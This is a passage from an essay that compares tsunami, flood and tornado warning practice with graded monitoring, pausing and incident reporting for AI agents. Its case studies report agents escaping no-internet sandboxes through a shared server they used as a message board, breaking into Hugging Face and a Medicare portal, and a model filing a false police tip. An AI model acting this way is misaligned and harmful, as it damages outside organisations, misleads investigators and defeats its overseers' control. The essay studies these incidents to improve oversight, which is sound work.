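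Seismologists had already argued about faster cancellations in 2005, after a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off northern California led to a warning for the whole coast from Vancouver Island to Mexico. According to GAO, some of them thought the center could have canceled within minutes instead of taking over an hour, because the fault had slipped sideways and probably hadn't lifted the water. The National Weather Service replied that such earthquakes can set off underwater landslides, which also cause tsunamis. But it agreed to warn an area about half as large after a similar earthquake.

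Splitting the coast by arrival time might have helped more in 2024. San Francisco had 81 minutes between the warning and the expected wave. The center could have warned the coast near the epicenter and put the Bay Area under a watch, then upgraded the watch to a warning if gauges farther north showed a large wave. Upgrading at 11:30 would have left San Francisco 40 minutes. That may be too little time to clear a crowded waterfront, and a broken gauge would leave even less, so officials would need to know how long an evacuation takes before relying on such a plan.

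### Sixteen warnings, no destructive tsunami

GAO reported in 2006 that no destructive tsunami had reached US shores after any of the 16 warnings issued to states since 1982. By that standard the false alarm ratio was 100%, but the count treats a warning as false even if a smaller tsunami arrived. It also stops before 2011, when the tsunami from Japan wrecked boats and docks in California harbors.

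The same report shows that the centers missed at least one destructive tsunami in that period. In 1994, a landslide and tsunami at Skagway, Alaska, killed one person and caused $25 million in damage. No warning in that period was followed by a destructive tsunami, so this one must have struck without a warning. A lower earthquake magnitude threshold would probably not have helped, because a landslide caused the tsunami.

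False tsunami alarms are expensive. Hawaii estimated that evacuating for one in 1996 would have cost $58.2 million, and NOAA cites a state estimate of $40 million for another in 1986.

Sixteen false alarms in a row don't prove that the centers warned too readily. Suppose an evacuation costs $58.2 million and would prevent $1 billion in losses if a destructive tsunami came. The cost-loss rule then favors evacuating when the chance of such a tsunami is above 5.8%. A center whose warnings were right 5.8% of the time would have a 38% chance of issuing 16 false alarms in a row.

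### Kamchatka and the value of distance

The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula in July 2025 gave some countries much more time to respond in stages. UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission reviewed the warnings in *29 July 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami* (2025). The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii sent its first message 10 minutes after the earthquake, estimating a magnitude of 8.0. A deep-ocean sensor then recorded the second-largest tsunami reading ever made by such an instrument, and at 52 minutes the center raised its magnitude estimate to 8.7. The final estimate of the tsunami's source used data from three sensors and came about 90 minutes after the earthquake.

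How useful that estimate was depended on the distance from Kamchatka:

| | Wave travel time | Left after the first sensor reading (35 min) | Left after the three-sensor estimate (90 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Northern Japan** | about 2 h | 1 h 25 min | 30 min |
| **Hawaii** | about 6 h | 5 h 25 min | 4 h 30 min |
| **North American west coast** | 7–9 h | 6 h 25 min or more | 5 h 30 min or more |

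Japan had to act before it had good data. It told about two million people to move to higher ground, and the biggest wave there was 1.3 meters, according to The Standard's *Japan lifts tsunami advisory after Russia quake*. A wave of 1.3 meters is within the range for a Japanese tsunami warning, although JMA announces every warning of that level as "3 m". The evacuation also caused harm. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025) reports that one woman died when her car went over a cliff, 10 people in Hokkaido were injured, and 11 suffered heat exhaustion. JMA lowered the warning to an advisory later that day and lifted it the next afternoon, about 32 hours after the earthquake.

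Chile had most of a day to prepare. Its tsunami center put the authorities on watch 16 minutes after the earthquake. The government declared a yellow alert after about 4 hours and a red alert after 12, and began evacuating the mainland coast after more than 15. About 1.5 million people left the coast, according to bne IntelliNews' *Chile lifts tsunami alert after Russian earthquake sparks mass evacuation* (2025). The warning lasted nearly 37 hours, and a gauge at Coliumo recorded a wave of 1.12 meters. Deciding in stages delayed the expensive evacuation but didn't make it small.

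The Pacific center's forecast of 1 to 3 meters would have meant evacuations in Costa Rica. The country's own models showed no flooding, so it issued only a maritime warning.

### A ladder of responses for agents

Grading works because the early steps cause little disruption, even if the tsunami never comes. Putting officials on standby, for example, makes a later evacuation faster. An agent operator can use the same approach with five escalating responses.

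Extra logging records more of what the agent reads and does. Slower execution holds each action for a few seconds so that the monitor can catch up. Read-only access lets the agent read files but not change anything or send data out. A pause freezes the run and saves its state. A shutdown ends the run and revokes the agent's passwords and keys.

The table uses invented figures for a run that could do $10,000 of damage. Moving to a stronger response makes sense when the chance of harm is greater than the extra cost divided by the extra loss prevented. For example, a pause costs $25 more than read-only access and prevents another $1,500 of loss, so it makes sense when the chance of harm is above 1.7%.

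| Response | Cost | Loss prevented if the run is harmful | Use above this chance of harm | Way back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra logging** | $1 | $1,000 | 0.1% | ends when the score falls |
| **Slower execution** | $5 | $3,000 | 0.2% | ends after a set number of clean steps |
| **Read-only access** | $25 | $8,000 | 0.4% | a second check clears the next change |
| **Pause** | $50 | $9,500 | 1.7% | a reviewer releases the run |
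| **Shutdown** | $100 | $9,900 | 12.5% | a new run with new keys |

If shutdown were the only response, the operator should use it at any probability above about 1%. With the full ladder of responses, the threshold for a shutdown rises to 12.5%, because a pause prevents most of the loss at half the cost. The ladder therefore lets the operator act sooner on weak evidence and destroy less work.

The right set of graded responses depends on the harm. Read-only access protects a database from deletion, but it does little about a leak if the agent has already copied the data elsewhere. Actions in the monitor's blind zone leave no time to escalate step by step, so they still need a check before they run.

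Claude Code's auto mode already has a simple ladder, since it blocks single actions first and calls in a human only after repeated blocks.

Like the 2011 warning, a monitor's score can be too low for a known reason, such as a log that was cut off or a tool output the monitor couldn't read. The operator should then treat the score as missing and base the response on the worst the agent could do with its current permissions. An agent that can only edit a test file might continue with extra logging, while one with access to customer records should pause.

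The first alert to a reviewer should then state that the evidence is incomplete and recommend an action, without giving a probability. Bolton and Katok's experiment supported giving people both a probability and a recommendation, but its participants saw probabilities they could rely on. A 2% estimate based on half a log could mislead a reviewer, much as the forecast of "3 meters" may have misled people in Iwate.

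### How many levels people can use

Alert systems with many levels are harder for people to follow. In a study begun in 2014, the National Weather Service found that many people misunderstood the word "advisory", and in 2021 it announced that it would drop the term. For tsunamis, that would mean either removing the advisory level or turning it into a second kind of warning.

The states and territories objected to both options. Without an advisory level, waves of 1 to 3 feet would trigger phone alerts and sirens and cause unnecessary evacuations. Two kinds of warning could confuse people even more than the word "advisory" does, and the equipment might not be able to tell the two warnings apart. Over half of the jurisdictions surveyed would have to update their siren networks.

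Sutton and Reynolds (2025), a disaster communication researcher and a county emergency official, write that people who got phone alerts in July 2025 wanted to know what to do, where to go and how long the situation would last. People could not learn any of this from the name of the alert level.

Software can handle five alert levels without confusion, so the lower levels for agents can be automatic and invisible to most people. Reviewers need alerts only for levels that require a decision, and each alert should state the decision, such as "release this run or end it". Operators should also test how each connected system responds to each level. If a system shuts down an agent whenever it receives anything labeled a warning, adding a milder warning will cause more shutdowns.

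Some responses on the ladder may not be worth keeping. If slower execution prevented only $1,500 of loss in the example, then at every probability either extra logging or read-only access would be better, and the operator could remove slower execution.

### Releasing a run quickly

The cost of a pause depends mostly on how long it lasts. The $50 in the table could be $10 for a review plus $20 for each of two hours that the work is on hold. If the reviewer took four and a half hours, a pause would cost $100, as much as a shutdown, and would prevent less harm. If the reviewer answered within 12 minutes, a pause would cost at most $14. It would then be the best response at any probability from about 0.15% up to the point where a shutdown is justified, and the operator would not need slower execution or read-only access. But a threshold of 0.15% would send many more runs to the reviewers, who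 might then take longer than 12 minutes.

Releasing a run as soon as its score drops below the threshold can make the restrictions switch on and off repeatedly. An operator can avoid this by setting a lower threshold for lifting restrictions than for imposing them, for instance by imposing read-only access at 0.4% and lifting it at 0.2%. Harmless runs will then stay restricted for longer.

The all-clear also has to be unmistakable. More than 17 hours after the Kamchatka earthquake, a bulletin from JMA's regional advisory center still mentioned the possibility of a destructive ocean-wide tsunami. French Polynesia asked that later bulletins rely on observed waves and that the last one state plainly that the threat has passed.

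Tsunami centers get better evidence during an evacuation, because gauges keep measuring the sea while people wait on high ground. Agent operators lack this advantage. A paused agent produces no new evidence, and good behavior under read-only access is weak evidence of what the agent would do with its full permissions. If nobody investigates, the operator will know no more after eight hours than when the pause began. A timer that releases the run automatically would only postpone the risk, so every pause needs a named reviewer, a deadline and a second person to take over if the reviewer doesn't respond.

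## From alert to action: floods and agent incidents

A correct and timely alert can still fail to save anyone. Flood services describe the path from forecast to safety as a chain in which forecasters predict the flood, an official decides to warn, a message goes out, and people understand it and act.

Losses along the chain multiply. Suppose forecasters catch 90% of floods, officials warn of 90% of those, the message reaches 70% of households, 80% of those understand it, and 70% of those manage to get out. Only 32% of the households at risk end up safe because of the warning. Perfect forecasts would raise that to 35%, while getting the message to 90% of households would raise it to 41%. Delays also add up. If a flood is six hours away and officials take four hours to decide, residents have only two hours left to act.

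### Turning many forecasts into one warning

The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS), part of the European Union's Copernicus program, sends flood notifications to national services several days ahead. It runs a set of slightly different weather forecasts, called an ensemble, through a model of Europe's rivers. It then uses the share of forecasts that produce a flood as the probability of flooding.

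A single probability is an unreliable basis for a warning, so EFAS has combined several conditions. For years, it issued a formal notification only if at least 30% of an ensemble exceeded the level of a flood expected once in five years. Three consecutive forecasts also had to agree, and the flood had to be at least 48 hours away.

Raising the probability threshold cuts false alarms but misses more floods, as it did in Verkade and Werner's tests in Glasgow.

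Requiring consecutive forecasts to agree filters out brief scares. Suppose the first forecast crosses the threshold before 80% of real floods and in 2% of quiet periods. A real signal then has a 90% chance of persisting into each later forecast, and a false one has a 50% chance. For 1,000 periods, 10 of them with floods, the two rules compare as follows:

| | Floods caught | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Warning time |
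|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warn on the first forecast** | 8 | about 20 | 71% | 6 days |
| **Wait for three in a row** | 6.5 | about 5 | 43% | 5 days |

The forecasts in this example come every 12 hours, so waiting for the third delays the alert by a day. Waiting also misses 1.5 more floods, but it saves the cost of responding to about 16 alerts. By the cost-loss rule, waiting is better for users whose cost-loss ratio is above about 9%, if the delay doesn't matter to them. Bartholmes, Thielen and colleagues (2009) examined two years of real forecasts in *The European Flood Alert System EFAS – Part 2* and found that taking earlier forecasts into account improved the system's skill.

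The minimum lead time prevents EFAS from sending late notifications. Forecasts generally improve as a flood approaches, so this rule discards some of the best evidence. It makes sense for EFAS because national services have better local data for the last two days. But a flood that first appears in forecasts 36 hours ahead counts as a miss for EFAS even if the national service warns everyone.

The delays from these conditions also add up. If forecasts come every 12 hours, and an alert requires three in a row that predict a flood and at least 48 hours of warning, the first of those forecasts has to come at least 72 hours before the flood. Similarly, an agent monitor that needs three suspicious steps in a row, and then three more steps to stop the agent, can't prevent damage done on the fourth step after onset.

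Flash floods develop too quickly for rules like these. The US National Weather Service relies mainly on radar, rain gauges and very short forecasts. In recent years it has aimed to give roughly an hour of notice on average and to warn of about three-quarters of flash floods. The Service calls the second measure "accuracy", but it is recall, so a forecaster could raise it by issuing more warnings, even if that led to more false alarms.

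### Kerr County, July 2025

More than 100 people died in Kerr County, Texas, when the Guadalupe River rose before dawn on July 4, 2025. The Weather Service later reported a preliminary lead time of more than three hours for its warnings, well above its average.

| Time | |
|---|---|
| **July 3, 1:18 p.m.** | flood watch includes Kerr County |
| **July 4, 1:14 a.m.** | flash flood warning, sent to phones |
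| **4:03 a.m.** | flash flood emergency, the most serious level |
| **4:22 a.m.** | firefighter asks for a county alert to residents of Hunt |
| **about 5 a.m.** | river peaks at Hunt at 37.5 feet, a record |
| **after 5:30 a.m.** | first county alerts reach residents |

The three hours end when conditions met the Weather Service's criteria for a flash flood, but some riverside camps were already in trouble by about 3 a.m. The first warning came well over an hour before that, while people were asleep in a valley with patchy phone coverage. At Camp Mystic, where 27 campers and counselors died, the director received the 1:14 a.m. alert, according to a family spokesman. The Washington Post reported that the camp began evacuating more than an hour later.

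The county had its own phone alert system, CodeRED. In radio traffic obtained by the San Antonio station KSAT, a firefighter reported a road sign underwater and asked for a CodeRED message telling people in Hunt to find higher ground. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents received nothing from the system until after 10 a.m.

County leaders explained their part to Texas legislators at a hearing that July. The emergency management coordinator had been ill and had slept until about 5:30 a.m. The county judge, who heads the local government, had been out of town, and nobody had woken the sheriff until after 4 a.m.

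A lower threshold for phone alerts might have given people more time to leave. A flood watch doesn't set off phones. If this one had, people would have heard about the danger in the afternoon, when leaving was easy. But the watch covered a large part of central Texas, and most places in a watch area don't flood, so the county would have had to accept many unnecessary evacuations.

After the 1:14 warning, the county needed someone awake whose job was to act on it, and a dispatcher who could send the message without asking permission. The forecast threshold does not explain the three hours that passed before the firefighter's request.

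### Valencia, October 2024

Floods on October 29, 2024, killed 229 people in the province of Valencia in eastern Spain, many of them in towns along the Poyo ravine, a usually dry channel. The warning stalled in the middle of the day, while officials were at work. The river authority measured the flow in the ravine and emailed readings to the regional emergency center.

| Time | |
|---|---|
| **7:36 a.m.** | weather agency raises its rain warning to red, the highest level |
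| **12:07 p.m.** | flow in the ravine is 264 cubic meters per second |
| **4:13 p.m.** | flow has fallen to 29 |
| **5:00 p.m.** | regional emergency committee meets |
| **6:43 p.m.** | flow has reached 1,686 |
| **about 7 p.m.** | deep water in the streets of Paiporta |
| **8:11 p.m.** | regional government sends an alert to phones |

The phone alert came 12 hours and 35 minutes after the red warning. The University of Valencia had already judged the same forecasts good enough to act on and canceled Tuesday's classes.

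The readings from the ravine show how a persistence rule, which requires several high readings in a row before sending an alert, can go wrong. An automatic alert at 250 cubic meters per second would have reached people just after noon. It would have looked like a false alarm by 4:13 p.m., and a persistence rule would never have sent it. An alert triggered by the 6:43 p.m. reading would have gone out 88 minutes before the real one, but still too late for people upstream. In another failure, the river authority sent no email about the ravine's flow between 4:13 and 6:43. For much of that time, the committee was preoccupied with a dam on a different river.

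Salomé Pradas, the regional minister responsible for emergencies, later said she had learned only that evening that the phone alert system existed. The regional president, Carlos Mazón, joined the committee after the alert had gone out, and announced his resignation a year later. The judge investigating the deaths has criticized the alert for coming late and for telling people to avoid travel, when many victims were on ground floors or in garages and needed to go upstairs.

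So sending the message earlier would not have been enough alone. The same message at 5 p.m. would have kept drivers off the roads, but it might have left other people in their garages.

### The Medicare portal: 83 days before anyone outside knew

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

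OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that its model had read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information.

| Stage | Dates in 2026, Australian time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| **Breach to OpenAI's internal record** | June 19 to August 12 | up to 54 days |
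| **Internal record to email** | August 12 to September 10 | at least 29 days |
| **Email to first reading** | September 10 to 11 | 35 hours |
| **Email to prime minister's office** | September 10 to 19 | 9 days |

The first stage is a detection delay. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It began the review only after a more serious incident in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). If no live monitor covered the run, lowering the alert threshold would have made no difference.

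The second stage combines review and notification. OpenAI says it delayed its notice so that it could finish investigating and send a full report, and it accepts that it should have shared its early findings before then. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its handling of the response.

A lower threshold would have helped here in deciding when to tell the victim, not in detecting the breach. Suppose checking a false report costs an agency $10,000, and leaving a real security hole open for a month costs it $1 million on average. The agency would want to hear about any report with more than a 1% chance of being true. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, so the chance was surely far higher by then.

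Waiting made the notice more specific. The notice identified an affected page, which presumably made the hole easier to find. But OpenAI could have sent the name of the page in August and the rest later, just as tsunami centers issue a warning first and revise it as data come in.

The last nine days were on the Australian side. OpenAI had written to a public tip-off address that Services Australia checked once a day. Its staff began testing the claim on Monday, September 14, after a weekend. On September 15 they confirmed the vulnerability and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, but according to Bot Mutiny they didn't contact OpenAI for details until September 22. Earlier in the month, the acting prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and later said that Altman did not mention the breach.

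A phone call to a duty officer would have removed most of that delay. OpenAI has since promised immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) describes a government review that recommends Australia consider mandatory reporting with time limits. A time limit would have to start at the first credible evidence, because one that started when the company finished its investigation would not have shortened OpenAI's 29-day delay.

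### A warning that reached the wrong people

The July incident that prompted OpenAI's review is more like the Kerr County flood, because people inside the company had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of unreleased models in sandboxes that should have had no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped through a shared server that supplied software packages, which they also used as a message board to swap discoveries. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

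| Date in 2026 | |
|---|---|
| **May 12** | first agent message on the shared server |
| **late May** | an OpenAI team notices agent messages and forbidden internet access |
| **July 4** | heavy agent activity knocks out the server |
| **July 5** | security team opens an incident |
| **July 8** | after the server's rebuild, agents regain internet access |
| **July 11** | agents run commands on Hugging Face's machines |
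| **July 19** | security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test runs |

The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. They treated the problem as a broken and insecure server. Their team closed a known security hole, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages. The hacking tests then resumed, and the agents were back on the internet by July 8.

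About six weeks passed between the late May observation and the break-in at Hugging Face. A more sensitive monitor might have produced the same observation a few days earlier, with little effect. OpenAI lacked a person who received both the May observation and the July outage report and could keep the tests switched off until somebody had explained both.

OpenAI responded better to the July 19 alert and began stopping runs the same day. But the alert came eight days after the first commands on Hugging Face's machines and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitor it has now deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, though this estimate comes from a test in hindsight on a known case. If the estimate is right, better detection could have given the team a day to act, provided that whoever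 answered the page stopped the tests instead of repairing the server again.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." It had no such information. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

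Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, close to the 83 days in the Medicare case. The delay includes both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it. Faster monitoring would shorten only the time taken to find it.

The delay did little harm this time, because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after a false lead for weeks, and each day of delay could have wasted more of their time.

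Submitting a form takes one action, so an alert after the fact could not have prevented this. A check before the agent submitted anything to a real website would have been useful, with a low threshold for forms that go to police, courts or emergency services. An agent that practices on random web pages loses almost nothing if it has to skip such a form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended behavior. The others include running commands on a server through a software flaw and working around access restrictions. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and that it notified every government agency involved.

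### Finding old incidents and reporting them

Anthropic began a review of its hacking tests on July 23 and found break-ins at real organizations. It notified those organizations on July 27, four days after the review began, compared with at least 29 days in OpenAI's case. But the earliest break-in dated from April, so the detection delay was about three months.

One incident took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a break-in from January that the July review missed because its search had left out a set of records. Anthropic found it in August while gathering material for outside evaluators, then widened the search to 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

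The July review missed the January incident because nobody had given it the right records, and no threshold could have fixed that. The first stage of the wider search did depend on a threshold, and a stricter one would have saved computing time but might have missed an incident.

### Who can stop the agent

The dispatcher in Kerr County had to ask a supervisor before sending a message that would have done almost no harm if it had been wrong. An operator can make the same mistake with agents by requiring a manager's approval to pause a run. If approval takes an hour, the fast agent that Modgil timed at 1.53 seconds per step could take more than 2,300 steps while the operator waits.

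Pausing and resuming therefore need different rules. The first person to see a serious alert should be able to pause the run alone, without having to prove that the agent is dangerous. Resuming should require a second person who has read the evidence. A mistaken pause delays the run, whereas OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests in July gave the agents another chance to escape.

Authority to stop a single run may not be enough. The agents in the Hugging Face incident passed their methods to one another, so stopping one would have left its discoveries available to the rest. The officer on duty needs the power to stop every run that shares a server, a set of passwords or a test with the suspicious one. Stopping them all is more disruptive and should require a higher threshold. The operator should set that threshold beforehand to avoid the kind of delay seen in Valencia, where the committee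 was still working out what to tell people when water was already in the streets.

The duty officer also needs a list of outside contacts and permission to use it. A company's lawyers and managers may have good reasons to review a public statement, but a short private notice to the owner of a damaged system shouldn't wait for their review. The owner may be the only one who can fix the vulnerability. In the Australian case, the owner's system had been exposed for 83 days before the first email arrived.

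## Whether false alarms make people stop responding

A duty officer with the power to stop every suspicious run may still ignore an alert, especially if the last fifty were false alarms. Warning services have long worried that the public will react the same way. According to *Crying Wolf*, an article from the Australian research center Bushfire CRC, the US National Weather Service said in 2010 that it was trying to reduce false alarms because it expected them to make people complacent. As Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012, the Service told residents who thought the storm was over-hyped to err on the side of caution. The evidence that false alarms make people complacent is less settled.

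### Trust, intentions and behavior

The cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. Testing for it properly requires comparing people who receive similar warnings after different numbers of false alarms. A low response rate alone doesn't prove the effect, because many people ignore even the first warning they get.

Researchers have measured responses to false alarms by asking how far people trust the warnings, asking what they would do next time, or finding out what they did. These measures can give different results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States about tornado warnings. After a false alarm, 44% expected to be more critical of future warnings, but 58% expected to be more likely to listen and follow directions. Those shares add up to more than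 100%, so some people expected both.

Responding less is sometimes the right choice. If only 1 warning in 100 is right and acting on a warning costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, people do better by ignoring the warnings. The cry-wolf effect is harmful when people stop responding to warnings that are still worth acting on.

### Experiments with shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the classic laboratory work, published in a 1984 book. In one version, volunteers received three successive warnings over the three minutes before a shock, and could protect themselves at any point. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. If people outside the laboratory behave the same way, a service that starts with a cautious message and upgrades it later will trigger many of the disruptive responses with its least certain message. But the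 result may not carry over, because a volunteer who knows that a shock is three minutes away has little reason to wait.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, varied the number of false alarms directly. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) describes the setup. In the experiment, 354 psychology students played the role of a company responsible for keeping a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a day, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, a cost-loss ratio of 0.2. Some students also got advice from a computer on whether to salt.

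The computer gave one group 45 recommendations to salt, of which 29 (64%) were false alarms. It gave another group 56, of which 38 (68%) were false alarms. The second group trusted the advice less, followed it less often and earned less money. The researchers called the effect moderate.

Some of that reluctance was sensible. Of the 11 extra recommendations, 9 were false alarms and 2 were correct. If both groups had the same weather, following all 11 would have cost $11,000 to avoid $10,000 in penalties. The second group could have lost money by following the extra recommendations, or by ignoring better ones along with them.

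Reducing false alarms slightly below the normal level made no significant difference, and reducing them a lot led to worse decisions. The cost-loss rule predicts these worse decisions, since a computer that recommends salt only when ice is nearly certain will miss many freezing nights. Showing students the probability of freezing improved their compliance and their decisions, and it helped more than reducing false alarms did.

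### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so they should be a good way to study, outside the laboratory, whether false alarms make people stop responding. Researchers have studied deaths, recent behavior and remembered behavior, and reached different conclusions.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used US casualty records from 1986 onward to compare tornadoes in areas with different false alarm ratios. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after the researchers accounted for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of the warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, report that Simmons and Sutter found an increase of 29% to 40%, but don't say how large a rise in the ratio this corresponds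 to. Casualty records can't show whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.

Trainor and colleagues therefore telephoned households within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning in their county and asked what people had done. Lim and colleagues later asked similar questions online and got a different answer. In the table, the odds of acting are the chance that a person acts divided by the chance that they don't.

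| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **People surveyed** | 804, by landline | over 4,000, online |
| **Places and dates** | 17 weather events across the US, 2008–2010 | 12 southeastern states, 2016 |
| **Official false alarm ratio** | over 50% in most areas | 87–88% on average |
| **What people believed** | 65% rated false alarms 1 or 2 on a 10-point frequency scale | 39% of warnings false, on average |
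| **Odds of acting if the official ratio is 10 points higher** | 18% lower | no significant change |
| **Odds of acting if the perceived ratio is 10 points higher** | no significant change | about 8% higher |

An 18% fall in the odds is modest. If 60% of people act where the official false alarm ratio is 70%, about 55% would act where it is 80%. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing fell more, by 39%.

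Chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The significance levels that Lim and colleagues report are consistent with a fall in the odds of at most about 6%, far short of 18%. But the telephone result is also less certain than the total of 804 interviews might imply, because the interviews covered only 17 events, and everyone interviewed about the same event lived under the same official ratio. Some of those events were violent tornadoes and two were false alarms, but the analysis didn't adjust for how dangerous each storm was. If the worst storms happened to strike counties with low ratios, people there would have sheltered more for that reason. Also, only 11% of the sampled households responded.

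The online surveys also have weaknesses. Respondents were recalling tornadoes that might have happened years earlier, and nearly all of them lived in places with very high false alarm ratios. For about 30% of respondents, every tornado warning in their county over five years had been a false alarm.

In both studies, people's beliefs about how common false alarms were were almost unrelated to the official ratio. Trainor and colleagues found that the official ratio predicted behavior but the belief did not, and Lim and colleagues found that people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. Neither study therefore supports the explanation that false alarms make people think warnings are unreliable and so ignore them. In a survey of 640 students, however, Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022) found that the odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1% for each extra percentage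 point of perceived false alarms (*Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*).

Lim and colleagues asked people why they had not acted on a storm warning. Of those people, 33% said they had not believed the storm was a threat, 21% had relied on previous experience, and 11% had doubted the alert's accuracy. Distrust of the warning was one of the less common reasons.

Evidence from hurricanes gives less support to the cry-wolf claim. Trainor and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter that found no significant effect of false alarms on people's decisions to evacuate in later hurricanes.

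In Carnation, Washington, repeated false alarms from the emergency warning system do seem to have made residents less likely to evacuate. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited, but "nobody's coming up", he told Nautilus (*Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*). One resident said she would still feel panic at the next alarm but would wait to find out whether it was real. These accounts are weak evidence of how common the effect is, but they show that people can still be frightened by an alarm and lose the minutes they need to escape.

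### What might explain the disagreement

Official false alarm statistics may not match what people experience. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area. Suppose a county gets 12 warnings in five years and three of them are correct, for an official false alarm ratio of 75%. A resident who was miles from all three tornadoes has had the same experience as someone in a county where all 12 warnings were false. This could explain why people's beliefs don't follow official ratios, though it makes the effect of those ratios on behavior harder to explain.

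People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning for something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them said that forecasters had lied. About 7% described a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. A tsunami warning before a small wave fits the first definition, and the December 2025 ShakeAlert message about an earthquake that never happened was a malfunction. Malfunctions probably damage trust more, but in this study people's definitions did not significantly predict whether they acted.

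Explaining a false alarm afterwards may help people keep responding. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a University College London briefing note, Mackie (2023) writes that people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, but that warnings for hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective at prompting action over time. When Trainor's team did its research, the Weather Service had no official way to tell people that a tornado warning had been false, or why.

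People can more easily see why a hurricane warning didn't come true, because they can follow the storm's path for days. In 2018, Honolulu closed down and boarded up its windows for Hurricane Lane before changing winds pushed the storm off course. Richard Wiens, an editor at Honolulu Civil Beat, argues that such alerts aren't false alarms, because the danger was real when forecasters issued them.

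The burden of responding ought to matter too, but it doesn't appear to be the main factor. Walking to an inside room for a tornado takes a minute, while evacuating for a hurricane means travel costs, traffic and fear of looting. Yet the evidence so far suggests that the cry-wolf effect is stronger for tornadoes.

A false alarm can be a pleasant surprise. Lim and colleagues asked people how they felt during a tornado warning and after one that proved false. On a five-point scale, relief was 1.6 points higher after the false alarm and gratitude 1.4 points higher, while anger hardly changed.

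### How lost trust changes the threshold

If false alarms do reduce later responses, each one does harm beyond the wasted action. Roulston and Smith illustrate this with a simple case in which forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the share of people who obey warnings equals the warning threshold. If forecasters warn when the probability reaches 60%, for example, 60% of people comply.

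When protection costs little compared with the loss it prevents, the best threshold in this case is 1/√3, or about 58%. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, the cost-loss rule sets the threshold at 1%, but by the researchers' formula, warning at that level would cut total losses by only 1%, because almost nobody would listen. Warning at 58% would cut them by 38%. The UK Met Office was using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather at the time, and the researchers suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it.

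That model fixes people's tolerance in advance. Sawada and colleagues instead let trust rise and fall with each flood warning over a simulated thousand years. How well a community prepares depends equally on its memory of past floods and its trust in the warnings:

**preparedness = ½ × memory + ½ × trust**

**share of damage remaining after a correct warning = 0.2^preparedness**

All of these quantities run from 0 to 1. Memory jumps after a damaging flood and then halves every 25 years. In the standard version, trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. Five false alarms in a row therefore lower trust by 0.5 and preparedness by 0.25. If preparedness falls from 0.75 to 0.5, a flood with a correct warning does 45% of its full damage instead of 30%.

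Very low thresholds performed badly in the simulations even when protective action was free, because the false alarms left people unprepared for real floods. Trust mattered most in places with high levees. Floods there are so rare that people forget them, and forecasters have few chances to regain trust.

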